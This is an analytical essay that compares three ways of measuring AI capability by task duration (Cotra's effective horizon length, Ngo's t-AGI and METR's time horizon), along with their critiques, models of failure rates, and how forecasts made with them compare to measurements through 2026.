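The definition also supports Ngo because a t-AGI only has to beat most experts, and most string theorists couldn't answer a question from Witten's unpublished work either. This argument doesn't apply to chess, where every strong player has the stored knowledge, or to ordinary jobs, where most employees can instantly answer questions about their own company that would baffle an outsider.

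Kwa and colleagues measured how much knowledge of a project affects task duration. They had both maintainers and outside contractors make a small set of fixes to METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would. So duration can still rank tasks of this kind, as long as the person being timed knows no more about the project than the AI does.

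### A month of reading and a month of research

By the end of the exchange, Byrnes had moved on to a different objection, that what a person does during the month matters a lot. He thought AI would soon be able to summarise a 10,000-page book, which would take a person a month, if it couldn't already, but that large language models would never be able to do a month of original lidar research.

The book takes so long mainly because people read slowly. At 300 words a page and three or four words a second, just reading it takes about 240 hours, which is more than a working month. A model can read much faster and can read many chapters in parallel. The research takes a month because each new concept builds on earlier ones, so reading faster doesn't help much.

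Ngo agreed that AI wouldn't master all one-month tasks at once. He predicted only that AI would master them closer together in time than people would expect without his scale. This is hard to test because nobody recorded what they would have expected without it. He fairly pointed out that a passable summary of the book isn't enough, since t-AGI requires one better than an expert could produce in a month. But Byrnes's point about duration would hold even if his pessimism about language models proved wrong and they came to do both tasks, provided they managed one years before the other.

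Scholl (2025), in *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, doubts that time is a sensible unit of difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to get through the Northwest Passage, but it would be strange to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. Digging a canal across Mexico with a shovel is also hard in a different way from persuading Vladimir Putin to end the war in Ukraine. One reader replied that METR had found an empirical regularity, much like the scaling laws for language models, and that it doesn't need a theory of difficulty. This reply works for the kinds of task METR tested, but those were mostly software tasks of up to 30 hours, so it is weak evidence about projects like Shannon's.

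### Learning a profession

Becoming a surgeon takes much longer than a year, which casts doubt on Ngo's claim that a 1-year AGI would beat people at basically everything. The commenter who raised this example added that people would still have a role in the economy if an AI could do every existing job but couldn't learn new ones, since new professions will keep appearing.

The objection is fairly weak for existing professions, because a model can learn much of the textbook material during pretraining and doesn't have to repeat a student's years of study. A new profession has no textbooks, so the system has to learn on the job. Ngo generally answered that people can divide projects longer than a year into parts. Medical schools, for example, divide their training into years, each with its own courses and exams, and a 1-year AGI ought to learn more in any one of those years than most people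 at the same stage.

The second year of a long task builds on the first, so the system has to retain what it has learned. It could keep notes, but Byrnes suspected that knowledge stored in a model's parameters can do things that knowledge in its input text can't. He pointed out that no input text would turn GPT-2 into GPT-3. If he is right, a system could outperform people over any single year and still be unable to learn a new profession that takes seven years, unless its developers kept retraining it.

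Long research projects raise a related difficulty. In mathematics, the hardest part is often finding the right way to divide up a problem. A very fast system with the reasoning ability of an average undergraduate might match a year of a mathematician's work but not fifty years of it. "Basically everything" is therefore too strong, although a system that fell short only in these ways could still do nearly all the work that people do now.

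### Good at code, bad at pictures

Because t is a median, it works badly for a system whose abilities are very uneven. Suppose the list has 51 programming tasks and 50 image interpretation tasks. The system beats programmers who get a day, but at the image tasks it only beats people who get one second. It is a 1-day AGI, but if the tester swaps one programming task for an image task, it becomes a 1-second AGI. Its t falls by a factor of 28,800, although the system hasn't changed. A commenter suggested having a language model generate the task list by a fixed procedure. That would stop testers from choosing a convenient list, but the result would still depend on a handful of tasks.

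Real AI systems can also fail at short tasks while succeeding at some long ones. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* gives the example of OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks. People scored about 73% and took a median of 112 seconds per task, while the best AI systems at the time, in 2025, scored a little over 40%. Yet AI could already find information quickly in texts that would take most people days to read.

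Abilities are more even within software. Kwa and colleagues found that models tended to succeed at the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 between models. This makes a single number more reasonable for METR's tests than for Ngo's much broader range of cognitive work, where a separate t for each kind of work would be more informative.

### Whether people have horizons

The AI Futures Project points out that people don't seem to have time horizons. A good programmer can write both short and long programs, while a poor one can write neither. Teenagers publish fan fiction longer than any Shakespeare play. Scholl similarly sees no way to describe what was unusual about Isaac Newton or James Watt with a time horizon, and takes this as a reason to doubt the measure.

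The AI Futures Project thinks AI differs from people in how it handles long tasks. When Anthropic's Claude played Pokémon, it spent hours wandering through levels that a person could finish in minutes, often forgetting where it was or repeating things it had already done. People given a hard task usually do better with more time, whereas the AI agents in METR's tests eventually stopped improving.

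The forecasters explain the difference using Cotra's effective horizon length. Developers train mostly on short tasks because these are cheap and easy to grade. The AI Futures Project guesses that the mix is perhaps 90% predicting the next token, 9% simple coding problems and short essays, and 1% everything else. People grow up doing tasks of many lengths, from taking a step without falling over to maintaining a friendship. They also learn from fewer examples, and evolution has prepared them for long tasks such as finding a mate. They therefore acquire general skills such as planning, organising and working out which ability a situation calls for. These skills let a person treat a long project as a series of short ones, so its total length matters much less.

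METR's records of failed attempts give this some support. Kwa and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4 from late 2023 kept repeating actions that had already failed in 12 of 31 unsuccessful attempts. o1, a later OpenAI model, did so in only 2 of 32, even though the tasks it failed were harder. Noticing that something hasn't worked is useful in a project of any length. But o1 gave up too early in half of its failures. The explanation also fits later models less well, because they learned to do many hours of software work without much practice on long tasks. Apparently they could learn at least some of these general skills from short ones.

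Under METR's formula, people have a time horizon of only about an hour. The AI Futures Project attributes this to participants giving up because they didn't want to spend months on artificial tasks for limited pay. That is plausible, but it also means the evidence that people have no horizon is mostly everyday observation.

Task duration could be a good measure for AI even if it doesn't explain differences in ability between people. A reader of Scholl's essay compared it to working memory, which limits people's thinking and is related to their general intelligence. Aliens with vastly larger working memories might differ in intelligence for entirely different reasons. Similarly, the difficulty of staying on course for hours could limit AI without explaining why Newton achieved more than other people.

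### Whether length itself causes failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple reason for AI agents to fail at long tasks. In this model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in the time a person would take. Its success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, like the radioactivity of a decaying substance. This half-life is the same as the 50% time horizon h, so the success rate on a task of length t is

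S(t) = 0.5ᵗᐟʰ

Ord's explanation is that a long task consists of many steps, and failing at any one of them ruins the whole task. This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't reliably do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of completing one day's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work in a row.

The model also predicts horizons at other success rates. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322 times the 50% horizon, or about 35 minutes for o3, whose 50% horizon is 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons, which would put o3's between 18 and 28 minutes. Ord knew that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was only a quarter of its 50% horizon (15 minutes against 59) and attributed the difference to noise. That was reasonable for a single AI model, but noise is a poor explanation when the other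 AI models' 80% horizons are also shorter than predicted.

People fit the model even less well. Ord observed that they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on tasks of twelve hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so the model predicts a success rate of about 0.4%. Ord's paper mistakenly gives this prediction as 6.25%, which greatly understates the mismatch.

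Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a formula that lets the failure rate change during a task. The chance of completing a task of length t is S(t) = 0.5^((t/h)ᵏ), where h is the 50% horizon. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, as in Ord's model. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values of k between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. With k = 0.37, the formula predicts that people succeed at 22% of twelve-hour tasks, close to what Ord had observed. Values between 0.63 and 0.82 make the 80% horizon 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizon, as METR found.

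In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord concluded from this that AI agents probably don't have a constant half-life. But a mixture of easy and hard tasks could also make the failure rate fall, as Ord had already noted in 2025, even if agents don't get better as they work. If half the tasks are hard, with a half-life of 20 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of five hours, the agent's 50% horizon is about an hour and its 80% horizon is about 13 minutes, or 4.5 times shorter. The failure rate on each task is constant, but the overall rate falls because easy tasks make up more of the successes as tasks get longer.

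Jacob Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers another explanation for why agents fail more often on longer tasks, which is that a longer task is more likely to contain one very hard step. In the model, random values are drawn for both the task and the agent. The number of draws is proportional to length for the task and depends on ability for the agent. The agent succeeds if its highest value beats the task's highest. Every draw is equally likely to be the highest, so the success rate is h/(h + t), where t is the task's length and h is the agent's 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore exactly a quarter of the 50% horizon, which is closer to METR's results than the ratio in Ord's original model. In his reply, Ord called his own model a null hypothesis that he expected others to beat.

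The table compares the formulas for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour.

| | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) | Hardest step decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 15-minute tasks | 84% | 74% | 80% |
| Success on 2-hour tasks | 25% | 35% | 33% |
| Success on 8-hour tasks | 0.4% | 9% | 11% |
| 80% horizon | 19 minutes | 9 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 52 seconds | 3 seconds | 36 seconds |

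METR's data isn't enough to determine which explanation is right because, as Hamilton points out, task length and difficulty are too closely related in it for anyone to separate their effects. Hamilton's formula fitted better for seven language models, and METR's S-shaped curve for another seven. Ord notes that their estimates of the 99% horizon differ by a factor of 20, which matters because a lot of useful work requires that level of reliability. Even the 50% horizon depends somewhat on the analysis. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one modelling mistake lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

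An experiment can separate length from difficulty by chaining equally hard problems. When Motwani and colleagues did this with simple maths problems, their model failed more often than it would have if its errors were independent, so length itself caused extra failures. But the model was small and the chains were artificial, so this is only modest evidence about agents doing real work.

### Where duration ranks tasks well

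Duration is most useful for comparing tasks of very different lengths. METR's tasks range from one second to 30 hours, about five orders of magnitude. Kwa and colleagues found that, over that range, the logarithm of human working time accounts for about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rates. An agent that often fails to configure a common software package, a ten-minute task for a person, is unlikely to manage an eight-hour optimisation project.

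Duration is much less useful for comparing tasks of similar length. Kwa and colleagues found that tasks with the same human time vary widely in difficulty for models. Models also do worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, such as those with limited resources or an environment that changes while they work.

The ranking should be most reliable when the tasks use similar skills, people start them without special knowledge, and they take a long time because each step depends on the last. It fails when people are slow at something computers do quickly, such as Ord's example of rote mathematics, which can take a person an extremely long time. It also fails for some tasks people find quick and easy, such as simple problems in spatial reasoning or intuitive physics.

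Researchers know least about how well duration ranks problems for which nobody can specify in advance what would count as a solution. Scholl argues that these tend to be harder than problems with a known test for success, partly because developers can train a model to pass the test. METR's suite contains only tasks that a computer can score, so its results provide little evidence about these problems.

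## How a measured time horizon differs from the two earlier ideas

METR could measure a time horizon because it kept to tasks that a computer can score. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 of them, mostly in software engineering and AI research. They include picking the shell script out of four file names, which takes people three seconds, and finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, which is rated at nine minutes. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, in more than 800 sessions totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks.

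They then had each AI agent attempt each task about eight times, counted every attempt as a success or a failure, and fitted an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds, t is the length of the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the part in brackets is zero and p is exactly 50%. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average β of about 0.6 on these tasks, so doubling the length of a task divides the odds of success by about 1.8. With that slope, an agent with o3's horizon of 110 minutes succeeds at 65% of 55-minute tasks, 35% of 220-minute tasks, and 22% of eight-hour tasks.

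An agent with a two-hour horizon has about a 50% chance of success on two-hour tasks overall, but its chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

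### The three ideas side by side

| | Effective horizon length | t-AGI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the time refers to | Data needed to tell whether a small change to a model helps | The deadline for human experts | How long people take to complete a task |
| What the number describes | A training problem | A system, across most cognitive tasks | An agent, on a particular set of tasks |
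| Standard of performance | None | Beating most experts | Completing the task |
| Reliability | Enough data for a chosen level of confidence | Unspecified, as long as the system wins on most tasks | 50%, or another stated rate |
| Range of tasks | Whatever the developer trains on | Most of the mental work people do | Mainly software, machine learning and cybersecurity |
| Measurable today? | Only roughly, and only with details of the training | In principle, at great expense | Yes, but with wide margins of error for the best agents |

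Ngo gives human experts a fixed amount of time and compares the quality of their results with the AI's, whereas METR sets a standard of success for each task and measures how long people take to meet it. An agent gets no extra credit for exceeding that standard, so its time horizon doesn't show how much better than people it is at the tasks it can complete.

Seven of METR's tasks, all research problems in machine learning, are an exception. People had eight hours to get the best score they could, and an agent succeeds if it reaches the average score of those who spent about that long. This is close to the contest Ngo had in mind. According to Kwa and colleagues, o3 succeeded in 40% of its attempts at these problems and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 4%. The human scores may be somewhat high because participants could use AI tools. Seven problems from one field are also poor evidence about most cognitive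 tasks.

METR also treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them out. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. Ngo's definition doesn't distinguish between work that can be divided this way and work that can't. Summarising a 10,000-page book, an example Byrnes discussed with him, is a month-long task on Ngo's scale, but METR would probably rate it much shorter, since several people could read different chapters at the same time.

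### The horizon length of GPT-3

People were already confusing training problems with trained models before METR measured time horizons. In 2020, two people debating Cotra's report disagreed about whether GPT-3 could have a horizon length. One of them called the phrase a type error, a programmer's term for using one kind of thing where another kind belongs. On this view, only tasks have horizons. GPT-3 only limits how long the horizon can be, because it can take in at most 2,048 tokens at once, or roughly ten minutes of reading. Its 300 billion tokens of training text contain about 146 million stretches of that length, so it was unsurprising that GPT-3 did well at some tasks with horizons of thousands of tokens.

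The other debater replied by citing Cotra's definition, which measures the horizon in subjective seconds per training sample. The debater argued that because GPT-3 had actually been trained, with a real average number of seconds per sample, it made even more sense to speak of a model's horizon than a task's.

The objector accepted that the definition allowed this reading and suggested that this was because Cotra's report mostly assumes that developers train a model for a single transformative task, which makes the training problem and the task the same thing. The two differ when developers pretrain one model on text and then use it for everything. A forecaster may still want to predict a later date for a human-level personal assistant than for human-level summaries, and the horizon is the only term in Cotra's formula that could plausibly differ between them.

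By the definition, the defender of the phrase was right if "the horizon of GPT-3" is shorthand for the horizon of its training. That horizon is the fraction of a second a person takes to read one token, and it stays the same whatever task the model is later given. The objector wanted a measure of how hard a task is. Cotra's formula needs something like that to give different dates for different abilities, but METR's task length is closer to such a measure than effective horizon length is.

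Cotra connected the two in a footnote to her report. It seemed to her that GPT-3 had not yet done anything that would require a typical person to learn something new or think for several minutes. Most of its successes were tasks that people can do in less than a minute from the description alone. She called this "consistent with the effective horizon length of GPT-3 being relatively short" on the tasks people gave it after training.

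Her description of GPT-3 was accurate. Kwa and colleagues later tested a close substitute for the original model, which was no longer available. The substitute succeeded at 65% of the tasks that take people 30 seconds or less, and at essentially none of the longer ones. But these results are evidence of a short training horizon only if models can't do tasks much longer than their training examples. Later models were also trained mostly to predict the next token, yet they can do tasks that take people many hours. GPT-3's limit of about a minute probably had more to do with its general weakness than with its training horizon.

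### Why no formula connects them

GPT-2 and GPT-3 learned from the same kind of problem, with the same very short effective horizon, yet GPT-3 did considerably better on METR's short tasks. An agent's time horizon can therefore rise while the effective horizon length of its training stays the same. It can even rise after training, if someone gives the agent better tools or lets it reason for longer. So a forecaster can't work out the time horizon from the effective horizon length alone, or tell from a measured time horizon how the developer trained the model.

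Ngo's scale and METR's both compare AI with people doing tasks, but converting one to the other can mislead, because Ngo compares the AI's performance with that of experts, while METR uses a fixed 50% success rate. Suppose that experts who get eight hours for a difficult software task succeed 30% of the time. A system that succeeds 40% of the time does well by Ngo's standard, but the task is still beyond its 50% time horizon. This could easily happen with METR's longer tasks, because the people who attempted them often had success rates below 50%. On easier tasks, the time horizon can instead make a system look better relative to experts than it is. If experts succeed at 90% of eight-hour tasks, an agent with a time horizon of exactly eight hours is clearly worse than they are.

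Both cases concern only software, while a t-AGI also has to outperform people at most other mental work. Kwa and colleagues chose a one-month time horizon as a milestone partly because of Ngo's description of a 1-month AGI. They add that an agent with a one-month horizon on software tasks would not be a 1-month AGI, though they think it might be quite capable in general, because AI's abilities in different areas have tended to improve together.

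Cotra's horizon and Ngo's t would match only if a system had to train on examples as long as its tasks, which recent models haven't needed to do. Even then, Cotra's formula would give only the computation needed to train on tasks of a given length. It would not show whether the resulting system beats most experts.

### Whose time counts

How long a task takes a person depends on who does it. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers to make the same repairs. One of these jobs, writing simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93.

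OpenAI's o1, which had a time horizon of about 39 minutes, failed at this job in all eight attempts. With the average slope, METR's formula predicts a success rate of 86% if the job counts as a five-minute task and 32% if it counts as a 93-minute task, so the contractor's time is the better guide. For another repair, which took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81, the maintainer's time is the better guide, because o1's average score was 0.875 out of 1. Contractors' times fit the agents' results better overall, but Kwa and colleagues had times from both groups for only four repairs.

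METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. An agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what someone who knows the project does in a day. Ngo's scale has the same problem, because he doesn't say how familiar the experts should be with the work. A system that just matches what contractors can do in an hour and a half might match only what maintainers can do in five minutes. Cotra uses people only to convert data into subjective seconds, so this ambiguity barely affects her horizon.

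People with similar knowledge also work at different speeds. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that time horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were all unusually fast or unusually slow, by about as much as individuals typically differ. For o3, the range would be 48 minutes to a little over four hours. Accounting for failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%, because a failure after several hours suggests that the task takes longer than the times from successful attempts imply.

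Random errors in the human times may have the opposite effect. METR estimates, using one rough method, that correcting for them could lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it can't rule out no change or a 60% reduction. These adjustments matter a great deal when a horizon of "two hours" is taken literally, but less when METR compares agents with one another, since an error in the human times affects all of them.

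### Different horizons for different kinds of work

The same model can also have very different horizons in different fields. METR estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks by combining published AI scores with human completion times, some measured and some estimated. The best models of early 2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes for maths contests, science questions and programming. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser, so a model with a 100-minute horizon in software would have a horizon of one to two and a half minutes at computer use.

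Trouble using the mouse explains part of the gap. The OSWorld paper attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate clicks. But agents did about as badly on WebArena, where they can read a web page's underlying structure, so inaccurate clicking can't be the whole explanation. Physical work can be harder still. METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

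A time horizon makes no sense for some kinds of work. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from these results suggests that its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes. METR declines to call this a horizon of 1,000 minutes, because the length of a video has so little to do with how hard the questions are. A person can also often skip to the relevant part of a video. Ngo's definition would still work here, since a tester could check whether the model answers better than experts who get a minute or an hour.

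METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude, and everyday work inside AI companies may fall far below the top of that range. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style horizons at an 80% success rate with figures from OpenAI and Google for real work at those companies. The METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

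The exact ratios are not very reliable. Naam inferred the models' horizons from a general index of AI capabilities rather than using horizons METR had measured for them. Naam also considers the objection that real work may include some tasks nobody could do. Such tasks can badly distort the result at a demanding success rate. If more than a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon. The direction of the gap is more believable, because METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

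### GPT-6 Astra by all three measures

Of the three quantities, the time horizon is the easiest to measure for a current model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, though METR had to build harder tasks first. In the suite it introduced in January 2026, METR had measured how long people took on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours (METR, 2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, which Cotra wrote after joining METR, reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon of 12 hours.

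*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) then added much longer tasks. Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information. If "can finish" means finishing them half the time, Astra's time horizon for work with checkable answers is about a working week.

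That figure applies when the model can reason in writing and use tools. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a test in which Astra had to answer immediately, without first writing out its reasoning (called a chain of thought, or CoT), and concludes that Astra's horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes. The tasks were different from METR's, so comparing the two figures doesn't isolate the effect of written reasoning.

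Even the shorter figure depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, which left too few failures to fit the curve. On the short-answer benchmarks, the calculation gave a horizon of 150 minutes. When the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail every task in them, the estimate for the same model fell to 19 minutes.

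The effective horizon length of Astra's training is unknown. An outsider would need to know how much of the training consisted of long attempts, how long they were, and how often the model got feedback to calculate it, and AI companies generally don't publish these details. If Astra's training resembled the earlier example of hour-long attempts mixed with next-word prediction, the average would be between two seconds and two minutes of subjective time, a tiny fraction of a working week.

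Astra's t is also unknown, because finding it would require comparing Astra with experts across most kinds of mental work. Some results suggest that it would do worse than the experts on some of that work. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested a later version of Astra and five other models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

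Epoch's employees know their own projects, so they are harder to match than most experts. Ngo's definition also lets a system lose on many tasks as long as it wins on most. Ngo thought the much weaker models of 2023 were already 1-second AGIs, so Astra's t is presumably well above a second. Whether it is closer to an hour or a week probably depends on how many of the listed tasks have answers a computer can check.

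## Forecasts made with these ideas, and what happened

In May 2023, in the comments under *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Kokotajlo asked how long it would take before AI could work towards goals over several days at least as coherently as a typical professional. In what he called a "very haphazard" answer, Ngo assumed that existing systems were 1-second AGIs and that a day had about 10,000 seconds, and guessed that t would grow by one order of magnitude every year and a half. At that rate, t would reach one day in six years, and he expected several days to take six or seven. (With 28,800 seconds in a working day, one day would take 6.7 years.) His rate amounts to a doubling about every 5.4 months, though he said he could probably be convinced to double or halve the year and a half.

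Kokotajlo expected growth in t to accelerate. To show how his view differed from Ngo's, he listed the t he expected in each year next to a column for Ngo that he filled in himself.

| Year | Ngo's forecast of t, as Kokotajlo guessed it (seconds) | Kokotajlo's forecast of t (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 5 |
| 2024 | 5 | 15 |
| 2025 | 25 | 100 |
| 2026 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 2027 | 500 | Infinity ("singularity") |

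He thought that once AI was really good at all tasks that take people about half an hour (2,000 seconds), a little more scaling would let it generalise to much longer ones. He also expected such a system to do much of the work of AI research, so that each further step would take less time than the last. He pointed out that the two forecasts would not differ strongly until it was almost too late for the difference to matter. For 2025 they differ by only a factor of four.

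Ngo's column fairly represents the growth rate in his comment but leaves out a more optimistic guess in his post. Starting from one second and growing at that rate, t would not reach an hour (3,600 seconds) until 2028. In the post, he judged existing systems to be close to 1-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from 1-hour AGIs, which would mean t reaching an hour in about 2025.

### How fast time horizons have grown

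Nobody has measured t, so the closest check on these growth rates is METR's time horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that it doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Ngo's rate is equivalent to a doubling time of 165 days, just below that range. But most of those years came before his forecast. For the period after it, Redwood Research calculated a doubling time of about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, so his guess was about right for those two years.

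Later estimates show faster growth. In January 2026, METR lengthened its test and removed some flawed tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, a post published shortly afterwards, reported a doubling time of about 3.5 months on the revised test for models released since 2024. The post's best guess was that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, because developers could not keep multiplying the computation they used for reinforcement learning. Growth had not slowed by November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, which is a little over three working days and less than the working week that news coverage had suggested. At this rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, while Ngo had guessed that this would take a year and a half.

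Kokotajlo was right that growth would speed up, but it has not followed the curve he predicted. His numbers imply a doubling time of 7.6 months from 2023 to 2024, 4.4 months over the next year and 2.8 months over the year after that. METR's measurements look more like a single change around 2024, when the doubling time fell from about seven months to about half that, followed by a steady rate. A likely cause is that developers began to train models heavily by reinforcement learning around then.

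Part of the jump may also come from using human time as the unit. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of task length. Difficulty for AI hardly rises across tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. OpenAI's o1 had passed this easy stretch by the end of 2024, with a horizon of about 39 minutes, so the stretch can't explain why growth has stayed fast since. Fithian's result also counts against Kokotajlo's expectation that tasks would become easier to master beyond half an hour, because that is roughly where difficulty starts to climb again on METR's tasks.

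It is less clear whether AI has become reliable as quickly. A commenter on the post about the 3.5-month trend noticed that horizons at an 80% success rate seemed to return to their earlier, slower growth after o3, though from a higher level than the old trend predicted. Opus 4.6 drew attention for its 12-hour horizon at a 50% success rate, but its horizon at 80% was roughly in line with this slower growth. This pattern was based on a handful of models, and METR describes the trends at the two success rates as very similar.

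The growth rates are otherwise more robust than the horizons themselves. When ErnestScribbler varied the assumptions about how long people take, doubling times changed by less than 10%. One possible bias remained untested because METR had not released the necessary data. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, the measured times for those tasks would be too short, and the error would grow with task length.

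The speed-up has already made METR's own forecast look too late. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and expected AI to reach a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would reach one month in about September 2027.

Cotra's recent forecasts are an example of overcorrection. In January 2026, her median for the best horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours in February. In March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. METR reported 27 hours in late November, which is close to her original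 median and far below the revision. She raised her forecast partly because people can split a month-long project into parts more easily than a day-long one, so progress might speed up once AI could handle a week or two of work. METR's results don't yet test that idea, because AI has not reached horizons that long.

### Forecasts in seconds, measurements in hours

The levels in Kokotajlo's table seem far too low compared with later measurements, but they were meant to cover a wider range of tasks. The table gives 25 and 100 seconds for 2025, and Kwa and colleagues at METR measured 110 minutes, or 6,600 seconds, for o3. Kokotajlo meant nearly all intellectual tasks up to a given length, including the ones AI is worst at. METR's figure comes mainly from software tasks, one of the areas where AI does best.

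METR found that horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. Dividing 110 minutes by those factors gives a rough range of 66 to 165 seconds. Kokotajlo's 100 seconds falls within that range, and Ngo's column is too low by a factor of about three to seven.

This conversion is only an illustration, because METR compared groups of benchmarks and did not measure o3's horizon for computer use in this way. METR also warned that the result for any single benchmark was noisy. Some kinds of mental work may have even shorter horizons, and "nearly all" tasks might exclude some of the work that AI does badly. The conversion shows that the forecasts and the measurement are compatible, but not which forecaster was closer.

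The table's forecasts for 2026 are 100 seconds and, from Kokotajlo, 2,000 seconds. Naam compared a horizon of 26.7 hours, reconstructed for the best models of September 2026, with figures from inside two AI companies. It was 133 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 177 times as long as Google's, so the companies' figures were about 12 minutes (720 seconds) and 9 minutes (540 seconds), between the two forecasts. These are horizons at 80% success, so the 50% horizons would be longer and perhaps nearer to Kokotajlo's forecast. They also cover only the work of AI companies, where one would expect AI to do comparatively well.

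Kokotajlo's last entry, the singularity in 2027, could still come true. He had since moved to later dates, and earlier in 2026 he gave even odds that an AI good enough to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which Kokotajlo co-wrote, concluded that such an AI would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. It relied on METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as the historical rate, and on METR's guess that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. The estimate supports Kokotajlo's idea that AI would accelerate AI research, but it provides little evidence about whether skill at half-hour tasks carries over to much longer ones.

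### Ngo's predictions for the end of 2025

In his post, Ngo also made about ten predictions of what neural networks would do by the end of 2025, and listed four kinds of work at which the best humans would still be better. He gave the predictions a probability of more than 50%. He expected most of them to come true within about two years, but added nine months to the deadline because other people might judge the results differently.

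He wrongly predicted that AI would beat any human at any computer task that a typical white-collar worker can do in ten minutes. Epoch AI's *Where's my ten minute AGI?* pointed out that in 2025 the best systems were still far behind people on OSWorld, whose simple tasks typically take under two minutes. Models got better at this later in the year, but the prediction covered every such task and every person, so a few everyday tasks that people still did better would make it false.

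Ngo's forecast about software was more accurate. He expected AI to design, program and distribute all but the most complex apps by itself. At the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, at 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). A simple browser game takes a person about eight hours, and on METR's average curve, an agent with Opus 4.5's horizon has a 39% chance of completing a task that long. So AI could often build a small app alone, though METR's tests don't cover distributing it. Early in 2026, agents wrote a web browser and a C compiler, which would take one person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, and the agents had unusually precise specifications.

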